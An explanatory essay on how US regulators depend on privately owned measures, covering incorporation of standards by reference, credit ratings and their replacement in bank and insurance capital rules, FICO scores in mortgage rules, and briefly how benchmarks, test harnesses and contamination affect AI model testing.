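# How public regulators rely on private benchmarks, data and scoring methods, from credit ratings to frontier AI

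## How private measures enter public rules

Governments often write rules that depend on privately owned measures, such as credit ratings, price lists, computer models, technical standards or tests. The owner chooses the method for producing a result, and the regulator decides what consequences that result has. Governments have long done this in banking, insurance, health care and product safety, and have recently begun to rely on privately made tests of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

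A 2018 US federal rule, for example, requires children's booster seats to comply with the applicable sections of ASTM F2640-18, a standard that the private organisation ASTM publishes and sells. Whether a manufacturer may lawfully sell a seat therefore depends on limits that a private body wrote. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which issued the rule, kept a copy for public inspection, and ASTM let people read the text on screen while the Commission took comments on its proposal. However, the on-screen copy was a 2017 edition, and the Commission adopted the 2018 one, according to an extract in the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018).

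### Data, upkeep and scoring

The simplest thing a regulator can borrow is data. State Medicaid programmes, for instance, have paid pharmacies based on list prices that private publishers compile.

A regulator may instead depend on a standard or list that an outside body or contractor maintains. Examples are the booster-seat document and the catalogue of known software vulnerabilities that a contractor runs for the US government. The government relies on these outside parties mostly to keep the material up to date. Anyone can read the catalogue, but it would quickly lose its value if nobody added to it.

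Scoring methods are the procedures that turn raw data or answers into the number a rule or decision uses. Examples include the methods that produce credit scores and the hurricane models that estimate losses. Many are proprietary, meaning that a private party controls access to them by licence, copyright or secrecy.

The distinction matters because each kind of dependence calls for a different check. An auditor can compare a list price with a sample of invoices, and a gap in a catalogue tends to come to light when somebody needs the missing entry. A score is harder to check because an outsider without the method can only compare scores with what later happens, which may take decades for severe hurricanes. An AI test involves all three kinds of dependence, because it needs a set of questions, somebody to replace them when they are no longer useful, and a procedure to turn the answers into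 a percentage.

### Naming a document in a rule

The most formal legal route is incorporation by reference: making a privately published document legally binding by naming it in a rule without reprinting it. US agencies must normally print their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and in the Code of Federal Regulations, the permanent collection. Under the Freedom of Information Act, outside material counts as published there if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves. It then has the force of law. The steps, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets them out, are these:

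1. The agency proposes a rule. In the preamble it summarises the document and explains how interested people can get hold of it. If either part is missing, the Director returns the proposal.
2. At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, the agency asks the Director in writing for approval and files a copy of the document.
3. The Director checks that the document is eligible (published data, criteria, standards, specifications or similar material) and that the people the rule affects can obtain and use it. The answer must come within 20 working days of a complete request.
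4. In the final rule the agency gives the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and states where people can examine it and obtain copies.

*When will the Director approve a publication?* (2014), in the government's online version of the Code (eCFR), has the same conditions for approval as of June 2026. An agency can seldom use the procedure for its own documents, because the Director presumes that those belong in the rule in full. On an archived Federal Register page, officials describe the procedure's main use as making privately developed technical standards federally enforceable, and add that the public must generally pay for a copy.

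Approval covers only one edition of a document, so the owner's later amendments do not become part of the law. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy* (2025) has the same wording as the 2018 print, and the eCFR lists December 2022 as the date of the last amendment to Title 1. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must go through rulemaking again, publishing a notice, amending the Code and filing the new text.

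The fixed-edition rule prevents a private body from changing federal law by revising its own document. But it also ties the law to texts that their owners have abandoned. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, withdrew a 2007 document on offshore safety valves and replaced it with a 2014 standard that has new test procedures and acceptance criteria. A regulation that named the 2007 document would still require it until the agency amended the regulation.

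Some measures can hardly enter public rules this way. In its 2018 handbook, since replaced, the Office of the Federal Register ruled out third-party websites, websites with dynamically generated content and finished software applications, although it might approve open-source code. The office would probably have rejected a live price feed or a scoring program that runs only on its owner's computers.

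### Suppliers, licences, contracts and joint research

An agency can approve a class of private suppliers instead of a document. It publishes criteria, firms apply, and a number from any firm that qualifies counts under the rule. Credit ratings entered financial regulation largely this way. The agency controls who may supply the number, but a supplier can usually revise its method without any amendment to the rule. This keeps the rule more current with the market than a fixed edition would, but it also lets the rule's content change over time.

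Buying a licence is quicker still, but what the regulator can then do with the product depends on the terms. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly licensed an AI product under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school had the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been boilerplate that the vendor would have dropped at the first request, which is itself a reason to read the terms. A federal agency would be in a stronger position, because guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, requires AI contracts to let the agency test what it buys. But Ho and colleagues point out that a new administration can rescind this requirement because it isn't in statute.

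An agency can contract a private organisation to build or run a measure. Before signing, the agency can negotiate ownership of the results, access to the method and a schedule of updates. Afterwards it has only what the contract provides, and the work may stop when the funding ends.

In a joint research agreement, a government laboratory and a private partner pool staff, data, facilities or know-how. Under the usual federal form, the cooperative research and development agreement, the laboratory cannot pay its partner, so the partner must have another reason to take part, such as early knowledge of the government's methods or the prestige of the work. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has a joint agreement with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers.

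### The American preference for private standards

In section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress directed federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" in place of standards written only for government. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) allows an agency to decline a consensus standard if using it would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but the agency must report its reasons when it uses a government-only standard instead. "Impractical" covers a standard that would not meet the agency's needs, would be inefficient, or would impose more burdens than another standard, so an agency with a real objection should be able to refuse without much difficulty.

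The definition of a consensus standard is stricter. The body that writes one must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, follow due process, hear appeals and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. ASTM's committees meet these requirements, but a company that builds a credit score or hurricane model privately does not. The statutory preference for consensus standards therefore doesn't directly support the use of such proprietary products. If no consensus standard would work, however, the Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to consider other widely used private standards before writing their own.

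Agencies have strong reasons to borrow private standards. An agency saves the cost of developing its own standard and gains expertise its staff may lack. It also has a standard ready sooner, because the document already exists. Manufacturers who already follow the standard have less to change, and adopting one in international use helps the United States meet its trade obligations. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) likewise cites savings for taxpayers, efficiency and competition.

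Public bodies can also choose measures that make them look good. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, federal agencies choose their own performance indicators. Ho and colleagues cite commentators who found that agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. Using an outside measure removes that temptation from the agency, but someone else may then have it.

The first risks concern who can read the standards and who can help write them. When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the Circular, some commenters wanted every incorporated standard to be free on the internet, while others replied that many standards bodies already offered free read-only copies. OMB left the Office of the Federal Register to define "reasonably available". *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), issued by that office, requires agencies to summarise a document and explain how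 people can obtain it, which falls well short of free access. Courts have since heard disputes over copyright in such standards. Fees can also keep small firms and public interest groups off the committees that draft them, a problem OMB tells agencies to weigh.

A less obvious risk is that agencies may examine some private measures too lightly. Under the Circular, methods of measurement and testing that are "primarily empirical in their formulation" ordinarily deserve less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. That is sensible for a thermometer, but a composite score that looks like a measurement also contains judgments about what to count and how heavily to weigh it. The agency still decides how much risk is acceptable, but if it sets that limit as a cut-off on somebody else's scale, a change in the scale changes how much risk the rule allows.

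Finally, lock-in keeps a regulator using a measure after better ones exist, because switching is difficult. Companies design products and write contracts around the measure, and the agency has to repeat its rulemaking to replace it. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to review each standard incorporated in their rules every three to five years, or sooner if needed because of safety or new technology. These reviews help only if an agency has the staff to carry them out. For changes that nobody is likely to oppose, the office suggests a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage.

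### Four questions for every measure

Four questions bring out how much a regulator has given up, and they apply to every case from credit ratings to frontier AI.

**Inspection.** The agency, the firms it regulates and the public may be able to see a score but not the data and method behind it. Anyone can inspect the booster-seat standard by buying a copy or visiting the Commission.

The owner of a private measure may update it on a different schedule from the law. ASTM can publish a new edition of a standard whenever its members agree, but the old edition remains in the rule until the Commission acts.

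**Who can change or withdraw the measure?** ASTM controls its document, but the fixed-edition rule leaves the Commission in control of the law. When a rule accepts whatever an approved supplier currently produces, the supplier controls both the measure and what the law requires.

Buyers of ASTM's standard, including seat manufacturers, help pay for it. In other arrangements, the money comes from taxpayers or from the company whose product will be assessed, and the incentive to be lenient varies with who pays.

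### A test of 100 questions

In AI, the borrowed measure is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare products or AI models. For example, a benchmark might have 100 chemistry questions worth one point each, and an agency might require extra safeguards for any model that scores 70 or more.

Testing a model requires a test harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model tools and records its answers. The imaginary model scores 60 with a bare harness but 72 with one that supplies a calculator and allows a second attempt, which is high enough for the safeguards to apply. So if a rule names the benchmark but not the harness, the same model could be subject to the safeguards or exempt from them.

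Now suppose that the model's training data included 40 of the 100 questions, with their answers. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination, and it inflates the score. If the model recalls all 40 answers and still gets 60 per cent of the other 60 questions right, it scores 40 + 36 = 76 even on the bare harness, with the extra 16 points coming from memory. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions and answers the owner keeps from developers so that they cannot train models on them. On 100 fresh questions of equal difficulty, the same model would score about 60.

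A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. If next year's models score 97, 98 and 99, the test is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. On a 100-question test, a score near 98 has a standard error of about 1.4 points (√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100) = 0.014), so a one-point lead means very little. Ho and colleagues list saturation and the leaking of test data among the weaknesses of benchmarks, which have difficulty keeping pace with new models. A review every three to five years would be far too infrequent. Ho and colleagues add that even a tool that accurately identifies which patients would benefit from a treatment may not improve patients' health at a hospital that adopts it.

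Held-out tests are hard to reconcile with the law on incorporation. An agency that names a document in a rule must file a copy and state where the public can examine it, but a held-out test loses its value once developers can read the questions. An agency that wanted to rely on one would probably have to obtain the results from a third-party evaluator, an organisation other than the developer and the government that tests AI models. It would also need some other way to assure itself and the public that the questions are sound.

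## Credit ratings in bank, securities and insurance rules

A credit rating is a private firm's opinion, written as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Ratings cover companies, governments and particular bonds, while credit scores cover individual consumers. On the best-known scale, grades from AAA, the highest, down to BBB are "investment grade", and lower grades are "speculative" or "high-yield". Three firms, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, issue most ratings.

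### How ratings entered the rules

US regulators first used credit ratings to ease requirements on banks. In 1931, as bond prices fell, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, announced that those banks need not write down bonds rated Baa/BBB or above, according to a history from the Cato Institute. In 1936, federal rules instead used ratings to restrict banks, barring them from buying "speculative" securities, with "recognized rating manuals" as the guide to what was speculative.

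Soon after the 1936 rule, the question arose whether a rating was decisive. The bank supervisors eventually agreed to accept bonds in the four highest grades, along with unrated bonds of equivalent value, and to treat a rating as one indicator of quality. Later accounts often say the rule gave ratings the force of law, which slightly overstates its effect.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, began using credit ratings in its net capital rule, which requires brokers and dealers to keep enough liquid assets to pay their customers. Under the rule, a firm subtracts a percentage from the value of each security it holds, in case it has to sell quickly. The SEC wanted to allow a smaller deduction for safer bonds, which it identified by grades from any "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), in effect an approved rating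 agency. The SEC adopted the term solely for this calculation, but by 2005, when it acknowledged in a proposal that it had never defined the term, federal and state laws and private contracts were also using it.

SEC staff decided which agencies qualified, through letters promising not to recommend enforcement action against firms that relied on a given agency. A 1976 letter confirmed Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The main test, according to the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007), was whether the predominant users of ratings recognised the agency as credible and reliable. A new agency would have struggled to pass this test without the status it was applying for. Critics also complained that the process lacked transparency, and in 2006 Congress replaced it with registration and SEC oversight.

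Bank capital rules later came to use ratings too. Capital is the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. US rules start from $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary loans, and a "risk weight" scales that figure up or down. Under a 2001 rule, an asset-backed security rated AAA had a risk weight of 20 per cent, so a bank needed $1.60 of capital per $100, while one rated BBB had a weight of 100 per cent and required the full $8.

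### Why an uninformative rating can still be worth buying

Investors once paid for ratings by buying printed manuals. Since the 1970s the big agencies have mostly charged the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond. An issuer that dislikes a grade can take its next deal to another agency, which gives agencies a reason to rate generously, though the need to protect their reputations limits this somewhat. AI developers who pay their own outside evaluators create a similar conflict of interest.

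The rules for combining ratings can help an issuer that shops around. Becker and Opp (2013) explain in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* that US insurance regulators used the lower of two ratings but the second lowest of three or more. A third rating could therefore help the issuer but never hurt it. For example, a bond rated AA by one agency and BBB by another counted as BBB. If the issuer bought a third rating and got AA, the bond counted as AA. If the third agency rated it junk, it still counted as BBB.

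Regulation also makes a rating valuable regardless of the information it conveys. Under the insurance rules, a life insurer's capital charge was 0.4 per cent of a bond's book value (its value in the insurer's accounts) for an AA rating and 10 per cent for a B. For a $100 million bond, the charge was therefore $0.4 million with an AA rating and $10 million with a B. Because regulators may intervene once an insurer's equity falls to twice its total requirement, the insurer in practice needs closer to $0.8 million for the AA bond and $20 million for the B, ignoring an adjustment for diversification that would reduce both. If equity costs the insurer five percentage points a year more than other funding, an AA rating saves it about $960,000 a year compared with a B. The insurer can then accept a lower interest rate on the bond, and the issuer can pay the rating agency out of the saving, even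 if none of the three believes the rating.

This means that heavy demand for an agency's ratings is weak evidence that they are good, which undermines the SEC's old test of recognition by users. Ratings aren't worthless, though, since investors still lose money on bad bonds and have some reason to want accurate grades. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) cites research tracing optimistic ratings before the 2008 crisis to long-standing weaknesses in the agencies' business model, and theoretical work suggesting that regulatory use could make those weaknesses worse.

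The ratings failed most visibly on mortgage-backed securities. To create these, a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and each higher tranche takes losses only once the one below it is gone, so agencies could give a AAA rating to the top tranche of a pool of risky loans. According to Becker and colleagues, S&P downgraded over 30 per cent of structured securities, which include mortgage-backed securities, in 2008, 50 per cent in 2009 and over 30 per cent again in 2010, and upgraded almost none. Errors that all run one way look like bias, although an honest misjudgment of house prices could also have produced them, because it would have affected nearly every pool at once.

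The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, put it more bluntly, calling the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and the three big firms key enablers of the meltdown. Egan-Jones (2026), a smaller rating agency with an obvious interest in the verdict, still quotes it in press releases.

### What federal agencies put in place of ratings

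Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gave every federal agency a year to review any regulation that required an assessment of a security's creditworthiness and any reference in it to credit ratings. Each agency then had to remove those references and substitute its own standard, which Congress did not specify (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings*, 2012).

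For ordinary bonds, regulators mostly replaced ratings with the regulated firm's own judgment. A national bank may now treat a security as investment grade if it determines that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full and timely repayment. Katten's *OCC Issues Final Regulations* adds that banks may still use ratings, but not exclusively. When the SEC (2014) removed ratings from the net capital rule, it let brokers and dealers assess credit risk under their own written procedures. These changes removed the outside measure, but supervisors must now check assessments made by firms that benefit from generous ones.

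For securitisations, meaning pools of loans sold in tranches, the banking agencies wrote a public formula:

K = (e^(au) − e^(al)) / (a(u − l)), with a = −1/(pK_A), u = D − K_A and l = max(A − K_A, 0)

Here A is the share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche starts to lose money, and D is the share at which it is wiped out. K_A is the capital a bank would need if it held the loans directly, with an adjustment for late payments. The agencies set the surcharge, p, at 0.5 for ordinary securitisations.

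Any part of a tranche below K_A needs a dollar of capital for every dollar invested. Above K_A, the requirement falls exponentially as the cushion underneath gets thicker, and K is the average of that curve between the bottom and top of the tranche. Before the minimum charge applies, all the tranches together need about 1 + p times as much capital as the underlying loans, so securitising a pool with p = 0.5 raises the total by about half.

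Take K_A = 0.08 and a tranche covering losses from 8 to 20 per cent of the pool. Then a = −1/(0.5 × 0.08) = −25, l = 0 and u = 0.12, so

K = (e^(−3) − 1)/(−3) = 0.317.

The bank multiplies K by 1,250 per cent to get a risk weight, because 8 per cent of 1,250 per cent is 100 per cent. The result is about 396 per cent, or $31.70 of capital per $100 held. For the tranche from 20 to 100 per cent, l = 0.12 and u = 0.92, so K is only 0.0025, which gives a risk weight of about 3 per cent. The agencies set a floor of 20 per cent, so the bank holds $1.60 of capital per $100, the same as it used to hold for a AAA-rated tranche.

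Anyone who knows the tranche's boundaries and the pool's late payments can check the result without a licence. No company can revise the method between rulemakings, and no issuer can pay for a better result. However, the formula barely distinguishes between good and bad loans. A pool of car loans to financially secure borrowers has the same K_A as a pool of car loans to financially weak ones until people stop paying.

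Late payments then have a large effect, because the rule counts seriously delinquent loans at 50 per cent instead of 8. If a tenth of the pool falls that far behind, K_A rises to 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.122. The risk weight rises from 396 to about 896 per cent on the 8-to-20 tranche, and from 20 to about 27 per cent on the senior tranche. By that point the bank may already be short of capital. A competent rating would have separated the two pools at the start. Because the rule does not, a bank that wants more yield for the same capital has a reason to pick the shaky borrowers.

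### The insurance regulators' replacement: PIMCO and BlackRock

Section 939A binds only federal agencies, but US states regulate insurance. Their chief insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which designs the capital rules the states apply. Since 1994 the NAIC has sorted bonds into risk categories (originally six), each with its own capital charge, and until the end of 2009 credit ratings alone determined a bond's category.

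The mass downgrades would therefore have automatically raised insurers' capital requirements. Becker and colleagues calculate that under the old rules, the requirement for mortgage securities would have been four times as high in 2009 as in 2008, just when insurers were struggling to raise money. The NAIC replaced the ratings instead. It invited bids to assess about 18,000 residential mortgage securities and asked for five years' experience, sound finances and safeguards against conflicts of interest. Twenty vendors applied, and the NAIC tested four finalists on individual securities before choosing PIMCO, a large bond investor.

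A year later the NAIC hired BlackRock, another very large investor, to assess securities backed by commercial mortgages. GlobeSt's *BlackRock Tapped to Judge CMBS Risk* (2010) reports 16 bids and says the NAIC and its consultants chose BlackRock for its methodology and experience with such securities.

The new calculation, as both papers describe it, works like this:

1. The vendor estimates how much principal a security would lose in each of several scenarios for the economy and property prices. The NAIC controls the scenarios, of which there were five at first.
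2. It discounts the losses and weights them by the probability of each scenario, which gives a single expected loss between 0 and 1.
3. One minus the expected loss is the security's "intrinsic value".
4. The insurer compares that with the value at which it carries the security in its own accounts. The capital charge is roughly the difference.

Suppose the vendor expects a security to lose 12 per cent and the insurer carries it at 90 per cent of face value. The intrinsic value is 88 per cent, so the requirement is about 2 per cent of face value. In practice the insurer rounds to one of the NAIC's fixed charges, here 1.3 per cent of book value. If the insurer writes the security down to 88 per cent, only the minimum charge of 0.4 per cent remains.

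The NAIC justified the change by arguing that the old rules counted the same loss twice. Accounting rules had already required insurers to write down most of these securities, which cut their equity, and a low rating then raised the amount of equity they needed. That complaint is fair, but capital is supposed to cover losses worse than expected, and the new charge covers little beyond expected losses.

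Becker and Opp illustrate this with two imaginary bonds, each bought at half its face value. One is certain to repay half. The other repays everything in good times and nothing in bad times, which are equally likely. Their expected losses are identical, so the old rules charged 30 per cent for both, which was far too much for the safe bond, and the new rules charge 0.4 per cent for both, which is far too little for the risky one. This matters for securitised mortgages, which resemble the risky bond because they tend to fail together in a bad economy.

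In 2009, the capital requirement for residential mortgage securities alone was 67 per cent, or $7.6 billion, lower than it would have been under ratings. By 2012, the requirement for residential and commercial mortgage securities together was $3.73 billion, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system. MetLife and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association saved $3 billion between them. Becker and colleagues, using data from a longer period, estimated the reduction at over $18 billion by 2010 and at about 92 per cent of the ratings-based requirement in 2015.

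Becker and Opp found that the new estimates predicted defaults no better than ratings did, which makes the capital savings harder to defend, though the estimates did carry some information that ratings and market prices lacked. They also looked for signs that PIMCO or BlackRock had favoured securities those firms held, and found none. The change in capital therefore came mostly from how the NAIC used the estimates, and little from who produced them.

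The investment-grade share of insurers' purchases of new commercial mortgage securities fell from 92.5 per cent in the two years before the change to 47.0 per cent in the two years after it. Over the same period the share for corporate bonds, which stayed under the old rules, fell only from 91.3 to 89.1 per cent, which makes a general appetite for risk after the crisis an unlikely explanation. By 2015 mortgage securities made up 40 per cent of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios. Most of these were old securities that insurers kept after downgrades, and Becker and colleagues describe the contribution of new purchases to the industry's overall risk as modest. In the published version, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) add that financially constrained insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded securities.

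The reform was partly meant to keep insurers holding their distressed mortgage securities, because prices would have fallen further if every insurer had sold at once. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that after the reform insurers were less likely to sell these securities, or to sell corporate bonds just to book a profit. They also found that insurers could buy more low-rated mortgage securities at a significant capital saving.

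Large life insurers gained the most from the NAIC's decision, which is consistent with industry influence, but they also held many of the troubled securities, so any rescue would have favoured them. Becker and colleagues point out that the relief also applied to securities insurers had not yet bought. This is more telling, because preventing a fire sale did not require it.

The NAIC has since changed parts of the system. BlackRock took over the residential work too and became the sole vendor for three years, according to GlobalCapital's *Blackrock takes RMBS contract from Pimco for NAIC modelling*. The number of scenarios rose to eight in 2022. The NAIC now assigns a single category to each security issued since the start of 2013, regardless of the insurer's carrying value, which removes the write-down effect for those securities. The modelled categories apparently still give insurers a capital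 advantage over agency ratings, according to *NAIC's Updated Grid and Bond Designations* by AAM, a firm that manages insurers' money.

Insurers help to pay for the vendors' estimates, though Becker and Opp describe them as paid for by the regulator. In 2023 the NAIC charged insurers $105 for each commercial mortgage security and $75 for each residential one. It publishes its scenarios and a BlackRock methodology document, so outsiders can see more of the approach than they could from a letter grade, even if they can't rerun the model. The modelling continues, and the NAIC's *RMBS / CMBS Securities Listing* covers securities modelled for the end of 2025.

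### Private ratings and the dispute to 2026

The NAIC has continued to rely on the agencies for most other bonds. Since 2004, a security rated by a recognised agency has usually received the matching NAIC category automatically, so the NAIC's own analysts don't have to assess every bond. More than 152,000 securities got their categories this way in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026). Private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors, also qualify, though the insurer generally has to send the NAIC the agency's written reasoning.

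Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to 12.2 per cent of their bond portfolios. These figures come from a June 2026 study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi, which Swedroe summarises in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, supply about 86 per cent of the private letter ratings.

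Li and colleagues compared bonds with the same letter grade and found that insurers were about twice as likely to record a lasting loss within a year on a privately rated one. The gap persisted among bonds from the same issuer, which largely rules out differences between issuers as the explanation. They estimate that lowering every private rating by two steps (from A to BBB+, for example) would have raised required capital by $4.5 billion on average from 2021 to 2025. They also add the five years up to $22.6 billion, but the average is probably the better guide because a capital requirement is a level to maintain rather than an annual fee.

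A change in the capital rules may have encouraged the shift. In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six categories with twenty, which raised charges for some insurers more than others. The insurers whose charges rose most had the most to gain from inflated private ratings. A September 2026 working paper by Alejandro Drexler and Andy Polacek of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago uses that difference to look for rating inflation, as Swedroe explains in *Market Knows Best*. The paper also separates default risk from the extra yield investors demand on bonds that are hard to sell, because a high yield on a privately rated bond could otherwise reflect that difficulty rather than an inflated rating.

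The industry says it uses private ratings for confidentiality. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that insurers with more private debt are not financially weaker than their peers, and that increases in such holdings were not associated with higher estimated insolvency risk. These findings do not test whether private ratings are inflated, however. An insurer can hold some assets with inflated ratings and remain solvent, particularly in years without a severe downturn, while holding less capital than the rules intend.

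Private ratings also complicate the idea that the problem is issuers paying for ratings. Egan-Jones says investors primarily pay for its ratings, "thereby assuring independence". An investor who might lose money wants an accurate grade, but an insurer whose capital charge depends on the grade has a reason to want a high one, as the issuer does. Jarvis (2026), in *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*, reports that Egan-Jones applied in 2025 to regain approved status for asset-backed and government securities, and that the SEC refused several weeks before October 2026.

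State regulators can't tell an approved agency how to rate, because federal law reserves that oversight to the SEC. They can only decide how to use its ratings. In November 2024 the NAIC gave its staff discretion to challenge a rating-based category they consider unreasonable. Mondaq's *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes* (2026) reports that staff couldn't use this power until July 2026, after delays in adapting the NAIC's computer systems.

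On 17 November 2026 an NAIC committee adopted a wider framework for checking agencies' ratings, which it had developed with the accounting firm PwC. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) notes that the committee's summary gives no starting date. According to Mayer Brown, the October draft provided for tests of past performance, reviews of individual ratings and an annual report. It would also provisionally accept existing agencies for 36 months if they met conditions such as supplying data. The NAIC promised to explain its analysis but did not commit to publishing every formula, so agencies may be judged by a method they can't fully inspect.

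The NAIC has retreated from replacing ratings elsewhere. It had planned to model collateralised loan obligations (securitisations of company loans) much as it models mortgage securities, and AAM's *A New Era for Insurer Investments* gave the end of 2026 as the expected date. In October 2026 a working group instead restored automatic, rating-based categories for them. The NAIC did change the charges attached to those categories, adding 11.77 percentage points for some thin, lower-rated tranches from the end of 2026. Under a separate proposal, insurers would report how much of their portfolio depends on private ratings and each agency's share, starting with their year-end 2027 accounts.

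## Credit scores in United States mortgage rules

A credit score is a number that ranks consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their debts. Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) sells the best-known one in the United States. Its standard scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower estimated risk. FICO writes the formula, but the data come from three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep files on people's loans, cards and payments. The files differ a little, so most borrowers have three slightly different FICO scores.

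FICO says that payment history counts for about 35 per cent of a typical score, the amounts a person owes for 30, the length of the credit history for 15, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 each. Consumers can check their own credit files for free and dispute mistakes. But FICO keeps the formula secret, including the exact variables, the points for each and how they interact. A borrower can learn that paying down a credit card will probably help, but not whether it will raise a score from 698 to 700.

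### How one version became compulsory

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and bundle them into securities for investors. They buy most conventional mortgages, so their credit-score requirements effectively become the industry's, according to The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender*. Both companies began recommending FICO scores in 1995. Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating FICO's prices, says they required FICO scores exclusively for nearly three decades, which "cemented" FICO's dominance, according to Ballard Spahr's *Senator Hawley Investigating FICO Credit Score Pricing Practices* (2026). The companies already relied on FICO scores when the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which now operates as U.S. Federal Housing, became their regulator in 2008.

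Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a particular version of the FICO score, known in the trade as "Classic FICO". It is a small group of models, one for each credit bureau, and the newest is about twenty years old. FICO has released several others since. Inman (2025) reported that by July 2025 many lenders were already using newer scores for mortgages they didn't intend to sell to the two companies.

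### Where the score enters

The score first affects whether a loan is eligible. Fannie Mae used to require at least 620, but in November 2025 it dropped that minimum for loans processed by Desktop Underwriter, its automated approval software. Loans assessed by a person still need a minimum Classic FICO score, according to Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026). The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, requires a score of at least 500, or at least 580 for a deposit as small as 3.5 per cent.

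Fannie Mae charges lenders an upfront fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and on the loan's size relative to the home's value. Lenders generally pass this fee on to borrowers. The fees below come from Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) and apply to someone who borrows $400,000 for more than 15 years to buy a $500,000 home.

| Classic FICO score | Fee rate | Fee |
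|---|---|---|
| 780 or more | 0.375% | $1,500 |
| 740–759 | 0.875% | $3,500 |
| 700–719 | 1.375% | $5,500 |
| 680–699 | 1.750% | $7,000 |
| 640–659 | 2.250% | $9,000 |
| 639 or less | 2.750% | $11,000 |

This borrower would pay $1,500 more with a score of 699 than with a score of 700. Fannie Mae waives the fee for some people, including first-time buyers who earn no more than the local median income.

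Investors also use the score to estimate how many borrowers in a pool will default or repay early. Some take on part of Fannie Mae's default losses in return for payment. Fannie Mae (2026) had to redesign the data files for those deals so that, from 26 October 2026, they could show either a Classic FICO score or its new competitor, VantageScore 4.0. The financial requirements for private mortgage insurers also need updating for new scores.

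### Why nobody could leave alone

Switching from Classic FICO to another credit score was expensive for users in the mortgage market, and each also had to wait for the others to switch. A lender who preferred a rival score in 2020 could buy it, but still had to buy Classic FICO scores to sell the loan. If Fannie Mae had accepted the rival, investors would have received loans they couldn't easily compare with decades of records, and would probably have paid less for them. Investors had little reason to build models around a score that appeared on almost no loans. Each new user of Classic FICO therefore made it harder for the others to switch, even if none of them thought it was the best score.

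Updating software adds to the cost. In November 2026 The Mortgage Collaborative (2026), a network of independent lenders, asked FICO to postpone a price change from 1 January 2027 to at least 1 April. The group said that lenders would have to update and test their loan-processing systems, pricing engines, application platforms and fee disclosures, even though the score itself would not change. The group wants the delay, so it may be overstating the work. FICO replied that several resellers had publicly committed to being ready on time, according to *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time* (Sexton, 2026).

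### From the 2018 statute to a second score

FHFA asked for public comments on the requirement in December 2017. Congress then passed the Credit Score Competition Act, part of a 2018 banking law, which required FHFA to set up a process for validating newer models. FHFA dropped its own review that July to work on the process, and published the rule for it in August 2019. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invited applications in February 2020, and FHFA approved two models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, on 24 October 2022. Both use "trended" data, which show how a person's balances have changed over time, and can take account of rent payments. These dates come from FHFA's *Credit Scores*, a page the agency last updated in October 2026.

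Under the 2022 plan, lenders would have delivered both new scores with every loan. The first target date, early 2024, slipped after objections from the industry and members of Congress, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. FHFA moved the date to the last quarter of 2025 (Fannie Mae, 2024), and on 16 January 2025 changed it to "to be determined". FHFA attributes this change to industry feedback, although Inman reported that the agency had suspended the timetable without explanation.

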